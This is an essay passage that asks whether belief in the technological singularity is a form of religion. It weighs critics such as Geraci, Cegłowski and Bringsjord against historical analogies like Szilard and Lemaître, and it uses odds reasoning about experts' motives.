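The scholar of religion Robert Geraci bases this claim on popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expect people to escape death by moving their minds into machines. As Geraci and Robinson summarise his view, these books take their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation, in which a perfect world replaces the present one. They note that Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and technology, found that such writers' promises conflict with most of those made by Christianity. The resemblance may therefore be closer in structure than in content.

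In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a form of religion that lets atheists imagine building a god instead of believing in one from the start. He gave ordinary objections, such as that intelligence is poorly defined, but he also defended judging an idea from the outside. He suggested that if strangers in robes and beads have an answer to everything, we may reasonably conclude that they belong to a cult without refuting their arguments.

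Judging believers in superintelligence by comparing them with other groups, without examining their reasons, can save time, and many groups that expected the world to change completely have been wrong. But the result depends on which group we choose. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and physicists produced one in 1942. We have to look at believers' reasons to decide whether they are more like a cult or more like Szilard.

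Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) examine the reasons for believing in the singularity. They compare it with the miracles of Christian belief, because both are important, unseen and distant in time. They argue that believers in the singularity have neither a proof nor good evidence from observation, and so believe on faith. They don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

However, something can be important, unseen and distant without being a matter of faith. Sea levels in 2200 are all three, and scientists can support a forecast of them with measurements. The case against the believers rests partly on the fact that Chalmers's first premise isn't certain, because human minds might do things that no ordinary computer can. But an uncertain premise can still have good evidence behind it.

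Vinge made a similar reply. He accepted that nobody could prove the singularity would happen, but said that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics and that experiments on future technology are rarely possible. He recommended considering several possible futures and watching for signs of each. People can now look for some of those signs by measuring how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

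In the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a commenter objects to the word "fideist" because Bringsjord and his co-authors set out to debunk arguments for the singularity, and people who rely on arguments aren't relying on faith. If the arguments are bad, the believers are mistaken rather than fideist. This objection works well for Good and Chalmers, who gave reasons that others could check, but less well for someone who would keep the belief after every argument for it had failed.

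In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), the religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon agrees with the writer Matthew Bailey that the singularity isn't a religion in itself but is compatible with religious views. This seems right, since one can expect machines to surpass people without expecting them to grant eternal life or deserve worship.

Geraci and Cegłowski may be right about why some people find the idea attractive, but a belief with religious roots can be true. The physicist Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked his theory partly because it reminded them of the biblical creation. In 1965, astronomers announced that they had discovered radiation left over from the early universe, and this convinced most physicists that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state.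 The radiation existed regardless of Lemaître's faith or his critics' dislike of the theory.

Motives matter when we rely on other people's judgement. Suppose an expert would predict superintelligence 80 per cent of the time if it were coming and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. The expert's prediction should multiply our odds by four. But if the expert longs for superintelligence and would predict it 80 per cent of the time either way, the prediction should leave our odds unchanged. Learning about a religious motive can therefore give us reason to disregard someone's opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion evidence for the opposite view.

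The same test applies to sceptics, who may want to believe that human minds are special. It doesn't apply to arguments we can check for ourselves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for example, Thorstad attacks the assumptions about growth, and the strength of his objections doesn't depend on whether anyone hopes a machine will save them from death.
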